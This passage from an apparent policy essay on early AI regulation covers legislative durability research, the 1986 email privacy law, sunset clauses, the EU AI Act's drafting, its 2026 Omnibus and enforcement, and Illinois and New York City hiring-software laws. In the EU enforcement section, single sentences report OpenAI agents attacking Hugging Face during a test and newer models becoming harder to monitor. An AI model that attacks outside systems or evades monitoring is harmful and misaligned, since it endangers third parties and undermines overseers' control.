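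Ragusa's most damaging finding for the argument over AI is that repeals mostly follow partisan opportunity, with little evidence that Congress uses them to fix defective laws. The two-period model assumed that a legislature replaces a wrong rule with the right one. If it repeals the rule without replacing it, acting now is worth only 0.5 − 0.3*L*. Waiting is then better in the first two rows of the table whatever *L* is, and in the third row once *L* is above 0.67. So even if an early law can always be repealed, it doesn't follow that it can be fixed.

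But formal repeal is only one way to undo a law, as Ragusa points out. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, but they amended it to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. Congress can also refuse to fund a programme, and a president can change how agencies run it. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003 and found that Congress commonly restructured or ended them. It was most likely to do so when its partisan make-up differed a lot from that of the Congress that created the programme. *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (Patashnik and Zelizer) argues that political scientists have paid too little attention to how fragile reforms are after they pass.

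Some laws are easier to change than others. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied what makes Congress amend its significant laws. Laws from diverse coalitions were less durable than laws from strong, unified ones. Congress was also more likely to amend a law if government had been divided, or the House and Senate far apart ideologically, when it passed. Their follow-up project (reported on the grants database Grantome) found that simpler and less divisive laws also lasted longer. On this evidence, a long, contested AI statute that passed with votes from both parties should be easier to reopen than a short one passed by a single party.

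Premature AI laws may also be less durable because legislatures pass them without much experience in the policy area. Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, recorded how long each of 268,935 provisions of federal law lasted from 1789 to 2012. The most durable tended to be those that Congress had deliberated on at length and passed after gaining experience in the area. This is reassuring about *L*, although the tendency is across very different subjects, and a short-lived provision can still do harm for a decade.

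### Measuring both numbers at once

The evidence closest to the model comes from Freitas-Groff's later economics research, which he summarises in *How long do policy changes matter*. He tracked more than 800 policies that passed or failed by at most 2.5 percentage points in US state referendums since 1900. Luck probably decided many of these votes, so the policies that barely passed should resemble those that barely failed, and any later difference between them is mostly an effect of the vote.

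After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had barely failed. Most of the failed policies that eventually succeeded did so within the first few years or decades. If we use the first figure for *L* and the second for *q*, acting now is worth 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38 and waiting is worth 0.40, which is about the same. If the second period counts for ten times as much, waiting is worth 4 and acting now is worth 2.9.

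That tie is partly a coincidence, since *p* and *w* are still invented.

Both figures are also rough proxies. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in force if some version of it survives, so a law would count as persisting even if the legislature had fixed its faults. The true *L* for a fault should therefore be lower than 0.8. A policy that narrowly failed and later passed wasn't necessarily the right rule either.

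Freitas-Groff's explanation of why policies persist is more useful for AI than his averages. He thinks policies last because people stop paying attention to them after the vote, and he finds no sign that people change their minds or that policies build their own support. Policies that directly affected more people, or that got more news coverage before the election, persisted less. AI gets a lot of coverage, so legislators will probably keep fighting over the best-known parts of AI laws, while an obscure definition in the same statute is more likely to survive unnoticed. In a smaller study of Congress, he also found that failed proposals often pass later in a weaker form, much as California replaced SB 1047 with SB 53.

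### A 1986 law about old emails

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 is an example of a technology law that stayed in force after its assumptions became outdated. It required American police to get a warrant before reading a stored email, but only if the message was 180 days old or less. According to Columbia Journalism Review, this seemed reasonable at the time because perhaps 10 million people had email accounts, and providers had so little storage that they deleted old messages, so hardly anyone kept an email for six months.

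Then storage became cheap, and people began to leave years of correspondence on their providers' servers. The rule, which Congress hadn't changed, now exposed much more of a person's private life. Galvin and Hacker call this policy drift, meaning that a policy's results change because nobody updates its rules. The two-period model doesn't account for drift, because it treats the harm of a wrong rule as constant, when that harm may grow each year.

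Congress knew about the fault but repeatedly failed to fix it. By 2015, as the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* reports, members had introduced reform bills in several successive Congresses, and three major ones were pending. Fortune (2016) thought the House's bill would probably become law, but it didn't. Soon after Trump first took office, the House passed another reform, which MIT Technology Review's *Why Congress Can’t Seem to Fix This 30-Year-Old Law* treated as a possible end to years of failure, but that failed too. Captain Compliance's *Email Privacy Act Introduced in U.S. House to Require Warrants* describes a newer bill, with sponsors from both parties, to abolish the 180-day rule, which was still in force. Forty years after the Act passed, Cooper (2026) proposes four targeted reforms in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*.

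A federal appeals court removed much of the law's practical harm before Congress acted, when it held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails, however old. Courts couldn't fix a fault in an AI law this way unless it violated someone's constitutional rights.

The Act is weaker evidence for Flynn than it may seem, because it gave email some of its first legal protection. If Congress had waited in 1986, it would have had to pass a good email law later, and it has failed to do that for well over a decade. Here *L* was high and *q* was apparently low, so waiting might have left people with less protection. The Act is also famous because it lasted, so it doesn't show how often laws last this long.

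### Ways to make a law easier to change

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Ragusa's account of repeal suggests why this might work: those who want to block a change normally have the advantage, and a sunset clause gives that advantage to the law's critics.

The Patriot Act of 2001 is a rough comparison with the email rule. It widened the government's power to demand business records, and Congress put an expiry date on that power. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. The power was due to expire in June 2015, and within a day or so of that deadline Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection. The email rule had no expiry date, so Congress never had to vote on whether to keep it. The deadline was not the only reason Congress acted,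 because Snowden's disclosures had also caused a scandal. Congress had renewed the same power several times before the disclosures, which suggests that without new information a sunset clause often just leads to renewal.

Sunset clauses can also end good laws. The 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapsed in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and the debate over renewal was only partly about whether the ban had saved lives. In the two-period model, suppose a sunset clause gives the right rule a 50% chance of lapsing before the second period. The expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units, so the clause would have to lower *L* by about 0.22 to make up for it. Callander's growing industry matters most here, because it would be stronger at each renewal than at the last.

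Companies that expect a law to change also have less reason to invest in complying with it, as the project report on Grantome points out. An AI company might put off building a serious testing team if the testing requirement could end in three years.

A review clause is gentler, because the law stays in force during the review. It should help if Freitas-Groff is right that laws persist because people stop paying attention. It doesn't help when legislators know about the problem but can't agree on an answer, as with the email rule by 2015. Review dates should probably also come early. Ragusa's ten-year peak suggests that a fault is hardest to remove after the first decade, and AI changes fast enough to justify a review well before then.

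Legislatures can also delegate, setting a law's aim in the statute and letting an agency or ministry write the details. The agency can then change a number without waiting for legislative time or winning a majority. In the EU, for example, a law can empower the European Commission to change specified parts of it unless the Parliament or the member states object. American agencies have less freedom here than they used to, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. If Congress wants an agency to update a definition, it now needs to say so plainly.

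Agencies can also lock in a technology, without a legislature passing a bad statute. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give the example of nuclear power. In the 1950s researchers were working on dozens of reactor types, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts", and its safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light water reactors went on to dominate the world's nuclear industry, although people at the time didn't consider them the most promising for either efficiency or safety. Regulation was not the only cause, since the US Navy had also chosen them for its submarines. Bryan and Teodoridis want AI rules that are easy to modify, and they would restrict developers in advance only where a harm is specific, foreseeable and preventable.

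An agency created by a law may be hard to remove if it turns out to be a mistake. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis studied federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that the risk of closure doesn't simply fall with age, contrary to what people used to assume. They explain this by supposing that politicians close an agency only after learning how it performs. Their model also implies that if closing an agency costs money, governments are least likely to do it when the deficit is high.

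If a statute's limit on training compute becomes outdated, an agency with the right delegated powers can change the number in months, but it can't decide that a law on hiring discrimination should have been about cyberattacks. The tools that lower *L* therefore help most with thresholds and definitions and least with a law's framing, which was the main worry of several people who wanted to wait.

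### Evidence that would settle it

Overall rates of amendment and repeal can't settle the dispute, because they cover good laws as well as bad ones. A better study would start with technology laws that had a known fault, and record when informed people first recognised it, how long it lasted, and whether a legislature, an agency or a court removed it. The study would have to separate changes that fixed the fault from changes that merely weakened the law, since an industry that dislikes a rule will describe weakening it as fixing it.

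To estimate *q*, the same study would need to follow bills that narrowly failed and check whether a better version passed later. American states have considered hundreds of AI bills, so within about a decade researchers could apply Freitas-Groff's method to close votes on them. If legislatures fixed most recognised faults within a few years, and failed bills rarely came back improved, the case for acting early would be strong. The opposite pattern would support Flynn's view.

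There are only a few cases so far. The EU amended its AI Act before all of it applied, and Colorado repealed its 2024 law, so neither law was locked in. Whether those changes corrected mistakes or were only concessions to pressure depends on what was wrong with the original laws.

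## Did the EU AI Act fix the law on the wrong target?

The European Commission designed the EU AI Act for software with a specific purpose, such as ranking job applicants. Nineteen months after the Commission published its proposal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had no specific purpose. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models before the Act passed, and the EU has since amended the Act once. Whether the Act fixed the law on the wrong target therefore depends on which of the original choices the EU could still change, and when.

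### A product-safety law for software

The proposal of April 2021 followed the pattern of EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Under that law a manufacturer states what a product is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose and can then sell it throughout the EU. The Commission sorted AI systems by purpose in the same way:

- It banned a few uses, such as governments scoring citizens on their social behaviour.
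- It classed a system as high-risk if it was a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its purpose fell within one of eight areas, including employment, education, policing and migration. Companies had to manage the risks of these systems, check their data, document how they worked and let humans oversee them.
- It required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot.
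- It left most other AI to voluntary codes.

OpenAI had offered customers GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, since 2020. GPT-3 had no single purpose, so the Commission's proposal did not require OpenAI to test it or disclose how it worked. The Commission had therefore overlooked a kind of system that already existed, though few people outside the field had used one.

The Commission did try to allow for change. The European Parliament's official summary describes a "single future-proof definition of AI". The proposal defined AI through a list of techniques, such as machine learning and statistical methods, and let the Commission update the list by itself. That would have helped if a new technique had replaced machine learning. Instead, one machine-learning model became able to do many jobs, and no update to a list of techniques could deal with that. Croy had objected to Collingridge that nobody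 knows in advance how much to spend on flexibility, and in this case the Commission did build some in, but in the wrong place.

The proposal would also have preempted national rules in 27 countries. Its opening recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, describes the purpose as a single market for AI in which member states can't impose their own restrictions.

### How general-purpose AI came into the law

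National governments negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, whose rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Slovenia held the presidency in November 2021 and proposed a new Article 52a. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, under which systems that can, for example, recognise speech, answer questions or translate "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Their developers would therefore have had no high-risk duties. If a customer turned one of these systems into a hiring tool, the customer would presumably have been responsible for training data it had never seen. According to Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, Slovenia's text also took more traditional software out of the definition of AI.

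France held the presidency next and reversed this in May 2022, deleting Article 52a and adding Articles 4a to 4c. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) explains that the new articles gave some of the high-risk duties to developers of general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems". The rule still depended on use. It covered a model that might end up ranking job applicants, but not one that might help somebody write malware, because writing malware wasn't on the list of high-risk uses.

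EU governments adopted their common position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT. The parts on general-purpose systems had not changed since late September, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. They left the Commission to set developers' duties later through implementing acts, which are detailed rules for applying a law. Developers could also avoid those duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, provided they did so in good faith.

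The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Article 28b of its version covered foundation models, which are large models that developers train on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, test their models throughout development, and register them in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. These duties would have applied however customers used the model, so Parliament's version was the first model-based version of the Act.

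Parliament and the Council of the EU then had to agree on one text. In a note from late 2023, the Council listed foundation models among three topics still to settle and set its own Article 4b against Parliament's Article 28b. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. They opposed "un-tested" rules and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards describing each model's capabilities, limits and testing. The EU would impose no penalties at first but could add them if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

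France, Germany and Italy, which had AI companies of their own to protect, argued that binding rules for foundation models were premature because nobody had tested them. They were right that the rules were untested, but so were the Act's high-risk rules, which the three governments were willing to make binding. By 2026 the foundation model rules had taken effect on time, and the EU was postponing the high-risk rules because they weren't ready.

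The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 placed binding duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavier ones on developers of the most capable. It let developers use codes of practice to show compliance, so the three governments got their codes, backed by law and fines. In a pre-adoption draft reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52a*, the article that singles out the most capable models has the same number Slovenia had used two years earlier to exempt general-purpose systems.

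The timing supports both sides of the argument over whether to wait before regulating. Governments were already debating general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, so the final rules weren't only a panicked reaction to it. But the EU was partly lucky that the law took more than three years to pass, which left time to fix it. If the EU had finished in 2022, the Act would probably have contained something like the Council's weak text, and the EU would have needed an amendment to fix it.

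### The rules for general-purpose models

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines that the Commission adopted on 18 July 2025. Roughly, the Commission expects a model to count as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video.

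Developers of all these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source developers can skip some of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk, which is the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also:

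- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each carrying out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days:

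10,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.5 × 10^6) = 10^25

When the EU adopted this number, training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reports a handful of companies developing such models.

The Commission can depart from the presumption in either direction. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it safe enough to leave out. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The threshold therefore mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make the case.

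The Act's recitals also count compute that developers use to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so most of the training behind "reasoning" models counts towards the threshold. This weakens Leicht's complaint that the threshold became confusing once developers improved results by letting models compute for longer while answering. But the compute a model uses to answer customers doesn't count, so the presumption wouldn't cover a modestly trained model that becomes dangerous when it runs for days. The Commission would have to notice and designate it.

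The duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to explain how companies can meet them. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, who must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed, while Meta refused.

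The code explicitly added catastrophic risk to a legal framework that had started with hiring software and credit scores. Leicht correctly cites the code as evidence that the EU needed yet another adjustment to keep up. But legislators leave details to a code so that experts can adjust them. The drawback is that a code is less binding than a statute.

### What the Commission can change by itself

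A delegated act lets the Commission amend specified parts of the Act. Parliament or the Council can block one within three months, or within six if either asks for more time. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power to adopt them. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

| Part of the Act | What changing it takes |
|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold, and other measures of a model's capabilities | Delegated act |
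| The criteria for designating a model below the threshold | Delegated act |
| The documents that model developers must keep | Delegated act |
| High-risk uses within the eight listed areas | Delegated act |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation |
| Banned uses | New legislation |
| The duties on model developers | New legislation |
| The dates on which duties start | New legislation |

The Commission can thus add a new kind of hiring software to the high-risk list by itself, but it can't add autonomous hacking, because that isn't in any of the areas the Act lists. This limit is partly deliberate, since elected legislators should decide what a law covers.

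The European Commission's *Article 51* still set the threshold at 10^25 in November 2026, although developers must have passed it many times by then. The law requires the Commission to change the number "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. One reason not to raise it is that doing so would exempt some models from safety duties just as such models were becoming better at cyberattacks.

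A fixed threshold can also miss capable models. Suppose developers learn to train equally capable models with half as much compute each year. After three years, they could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only 1.25 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Raising the threshold would make this worse, and lowering it would cover many ordinary models. If the threshold misses more capable models and covers more ordinary ones over time, the Commission will need other measures, such as test results, which the Act already lets it add. The lack of a revision isn't evidence of lock-in by itself, but it will be if the Commission keeps relying on an outdated number that it has the power to replace.

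### The 2026 Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act and two related laws. Negotiators agreed on it on 6 May 2026 and member states confirmed the deal a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started. The main changes, with the reasons in the recitals of European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are these:

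| Change | Official reason |
|---|---|
| High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the eight areas (instead of August 2026) and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products (instead of August 2027) | Technical standards and national authorities were late |
| Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, and no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it | The old duty was a burden, especially on smaller firms |
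| Machinery comes under its own law instead of most of the AI Act | The two laws overlapped |
| Software that only adds convenience or efficiency to a product no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people | The old definition was unclear and could cover too much |
| More companies may use sensitive personal data to look for bias | Companies that use AI can cause bias, as well as those that develop it |
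| New bans cover AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material | Such tools had spread since the Act passed |
| The AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and can inspect premises and impose fines | Enforcement needed to be more coherent |

The final law was a compromise. In April, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) still listed five open points, including the new bans, the definition of a safety component and a six-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content. The law set the grace period at four months.

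The Omnibus changed only one paragraph in the six-article chapter on general-purpose models, the one on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code through an implementing act, and must publish an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the recitals, codes don't need that approval because they don't give companies a legal presumption of compliance.

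### Corrections and concessions

The main official reason for the delay, a lack of technical standards, was a real problem. The Act sets general requirements, such as that a high-risk system be appropriately accurate, and relies on European standards bodies to work out the technical details. Without standards, a company making hiring software in August 2026 would have had to guess how to comply, and in some countries there was no authority to ask. The EU legislated before the technical work was ready, so its law, like Colorado's, set out a remedy too early, though it was not too early to address the harm.

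But the Commission was also under heavy pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused any pause that month, but in November it proposed a delay. People already knew in July that the standards were late, so their lateness alone doesn't explain the change of mind. However, the July refusal also covered the rules for general-purpose models, which did start on time in August 2025.

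The delay also adds 16 months of products to an exemption. A high-risk system that a company first sells before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements. Developers change software often, so many products may lose the exemption quickly, but a company could also hold back improvements so that its product keeps the exemption. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

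The Act's faults are better judged one by one than all together. The wider permission to use sensitive data to check for bias corrected an error, since the original Act gave it to developers of high-risk systems but not to the employers and lenders who use them. The new bans filled a gap. The weaker duty on staff training looks more like a concession, because the recital mainly cites companies' experience and costs. The EU's data protection authorities, which had no compliance costs to save, had advised keeping the original duty.

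Those authorities have no commercial stake in weaker rules, so their positions help distinguish corrections from concessions. They had also objected to a Commission proposal to drop the registration requirement for certain systems that fall within a listed area but that companies judge not to be high-risk. The final law kept registration in a shorter form, so Parliament and the Council resisted some of the loosening.

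Another useful sign is whether the remedy matches the fault. The Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to start when the standards were ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that legislators chose fixed dates instead. The Commission's approach would have fitted the official reason more closely, but industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards, so companies that disliked the duties could have gained from slow work. Fixed dates probably gave better protection against that pressure.

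If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the duties again, late standards will look like a much weaker explanation for the first delay. By August 2028, the Commission must write requirements for machinery that give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. If those requirements are weaker, the change will have removed protection as well as duplication. For now, the delay seems to have been a correction that companies also lobbied for, with some concessions attached. None of the amendments addressed the complaint that the Act was aimed at the wrong kind of AI.

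### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after developers' duties did. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

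The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* points out that the requests were not so simple, despite the heading "Simple request for information".

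According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, by November the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It had asked, too, about reports that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also summarises an open letter, whose signatories included Stuart Russell, urging EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories object that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the capacity to check those claims, for example about compute. If the AI Office can't check, a developer could understate its training compute and avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

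The new bans on sexual images took effect on 2 December, and the same day the Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta questions about "nudification" apps under a separate law on online platforms (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). By early December the Commission had apparently not gone beyond asking questions of any developer of a general-purpose model. Four months is too short to tell whether it is being careful or is reluctant to use its powers against American companies.

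Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner in charge, defended the Act in October on the grounds that its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model may limit that claim, because it leaves out models in research and development that a company hasn't put on the market. If a company later releases such a model, the Commission can ask about its whole development. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and a model that stays inside the company may escape the rules, though it could do as much damage. This limit comes from product-safety law, which deals with goods that a company sells.

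### How much of the 2021 design survives

The original design still takes up most of the Act. The chapter on general-purpose models has 6 of the Act's original 113 articles, and much of the rest concerns AI systems, the purposes they serve and the authorities that check them. Even the Omnibus fitted new technology into the old structure. It added a list of categories for the bodies that certify high-risk products, and the last one covers "other emerging AI technologies", including agents. This makes an agent one more type of component to certify, which makes sense if the agent controls a medical device but has little relevance if it breaks into a company's servers.

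But a long section of a law doesn't necessarily draw regulators' attention away from a short one. By December 2026 the AI Office was questioning developers under the six articles on models, while most duties on high-risk systems would not apply for another year or more. The use-based rules also had a sensible target, since hiring software can discriminate whether or not general-purpose models exist.

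In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), Leicht suggested that the Act had hurt safety advocates politically. They wanted its rules on general-purpose models, and he considered those rules valuable, but saving them meant helping to rescue a huge bill that industry and right-wing parties disliked. He thought the Act had used up a lot of goodwill and tied the advocates to unpopular allies. He would have put more effort into building institutions such as government AI safety institutes, which faced much less opposition, and waited for the risks to become more tangible before pushing for binding rules.

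The Omnibus is a partial test of this. If the unpopularity of the high-risk rules had spread to the rules on models, the EU could easily have used it to weaken both. Instead, it reopened the high-risk rules and left the model rules almost alone. Parliament approved the text in June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July. The model rules may have survived because companies found them tolerable, which would be less reassuring. Even so, the Act gave the EU an AI Office with legal powers before the incidents that it is now investigating. If the EU had waited for tangible risks, it would have started writing its rules that summer.

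So far, the EU seems able to change an AI law faster than Flynn or Clark would have expected. It corrected the Act's biggest omission before passage, and the Omnibus went from proposal to law in force in about eight months. But both changes happened in unusual circumstances. ChatGPT arrived while the text was still open, and the approaching start of the high-risk duties forced legislators to act in 2026. Nothing similar forces them to reconsider the eight high-risk areas. The Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether to add new ones. If a use outside the list has caused serious harm by then, the EU's response will be a better test of whether the framing is locked in.

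## What became of the first US state and local laws on AI harms

American states and cities began passing laws on AI harms several years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Their laws were much shorter, so legislators could rewrite one in a few weeks. The main questions about each law are what it targeted, whether it worked, whether legislators changed it and whether other places copied it.

### Illinois and the video interview

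Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act of 2019 targeted software that scores recorded job interviews. Some of this software claimed to judge applicants partly from their facial expressions. Employers must get the applicant's consent, explain in general terms how the software works and what it looks for, and delete the recording within 30 days if the applicant asks.

The act probably changed little. It doesn't define artificial intelligence, sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. Applicants who later sued HireVue, the best-known company in the field, relied on a 2008 Illinois law on biometric data, which lets people sue for damages. HireVue announced in January 2021, about a year after the act took effect, that it had stopped analysing faces, so the practice that had most alarmed people was already disappearing. The act never covered software that sorts written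 applications.

Illinois legislators kept the act and built on it. In 2021 they required employers that rely solely on software to decide who gets an in-person interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state every year. In 2024 they passed HB 3773, which went much further by amending the Illinois Human Rights Act, the state's main discrimination law. Since 1 January 2026, the amendment has required employers to give notice of AI use and banned them from using AI to discriminate in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The ban covers hiring, promotion and dismissal with any kind of AI, and an employer can break it without meaning to discriminate. The weak first law evidently didn't block a stronger one, though five years passed between them.

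### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covered a wider range of hiring software and required statistics rather than consent. The City Council passed it in late 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, held two rounds of public comment and postponed the start twice, so enforcement began only in July 2023.

Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares selection rates as the four-fifths rule does, by sex, by racial or ethnic group and by each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 60% of white women score above the median, the highest share of any group, and 45% of Hispanic men do.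 The ratio for Hispanic men is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. That is below 0.80, but the employer can publish it and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum. Other discrimination laws still apply.

The law's reach depends on its definition of a covered tool. It applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the department's rules read that narrowly. Under those rules, an employer needs an audit only if it does one of these things:

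- relies on the software's score or ranking alone
- gives the score more weight than any other criterion
- uses the score to overrule conclusions it reached in other ways, including human decisions.

Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties. If one gives the score 40% of the weight, the interview 30% and experience 30%, it needs an audit. If the other gives the score 35%, the interview 35% and experience 30%, it doesn't, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor. Each employer decides whether it needs an audit, and the law offers applicants no formal way to challenge the decision.

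### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what applicants could find in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched for the required documents of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

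It is tempting to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the researchers warn against this. An employer with nothing on its website might:

- use no covered tool
- use one without having heard of the law
- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit that it chose not to publish
- send its notices to applicants by email or post
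- have put the documents somewhere hard to find.

Only some of the missing audits are violations, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this null compliance. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. With 14 audits among 267 employers, the rate would be about 50% if 10% of the employers used a covered tool, and about 7% if 80% did.

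The employers' answers are inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. If that is common, the law has reduced the use of hiring software in the city, though the human decisions that replaced it may be no fairer. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it shows little about warehouses or shops.

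The published audits looked suspiciously good. Only 9 of their 386 ratios were below 0.8, but in a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These clients risk a fine of up to $1,500 a day if somebody complains, but publishing a ratio of 0.6 would give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. The law therefore gives employers with the worst results the strongest reason not to publish them.

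The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the department had found one possible violation among 32 companies and that the Comptroller's auditors found 17 it had missed.

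According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to spot violations when employers disclosed nothing. The Cornell students had met the same problem two years earlier. The department is partly excused because the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. But the Comptroller's auditors found much more than the department did, so a lack of powers can't be the whole explanation.

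The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law 25* (2026), which orders a study of how hiring software and other algorithmic tools affect employees. The department wrote the narrow definition of a covered tool in its own rules, so it could widen that definition without a new Council vote, though agencies may leave such details unchanged for years.

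Few places have copied New York City's audit requirement. Legislators in New Jersey and New York State introduced bills to require similar audits, but none had become law by the end of 2025. California's Civil Rights Council instead issued rules, in force since October 2025, that let courts in discrimination suits consider whether an employer tested its software for bias. An employer in California can therefore use its testing in its defence, whereas in New York City an audit is mostly a legal risk.

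### Colorado's two laws

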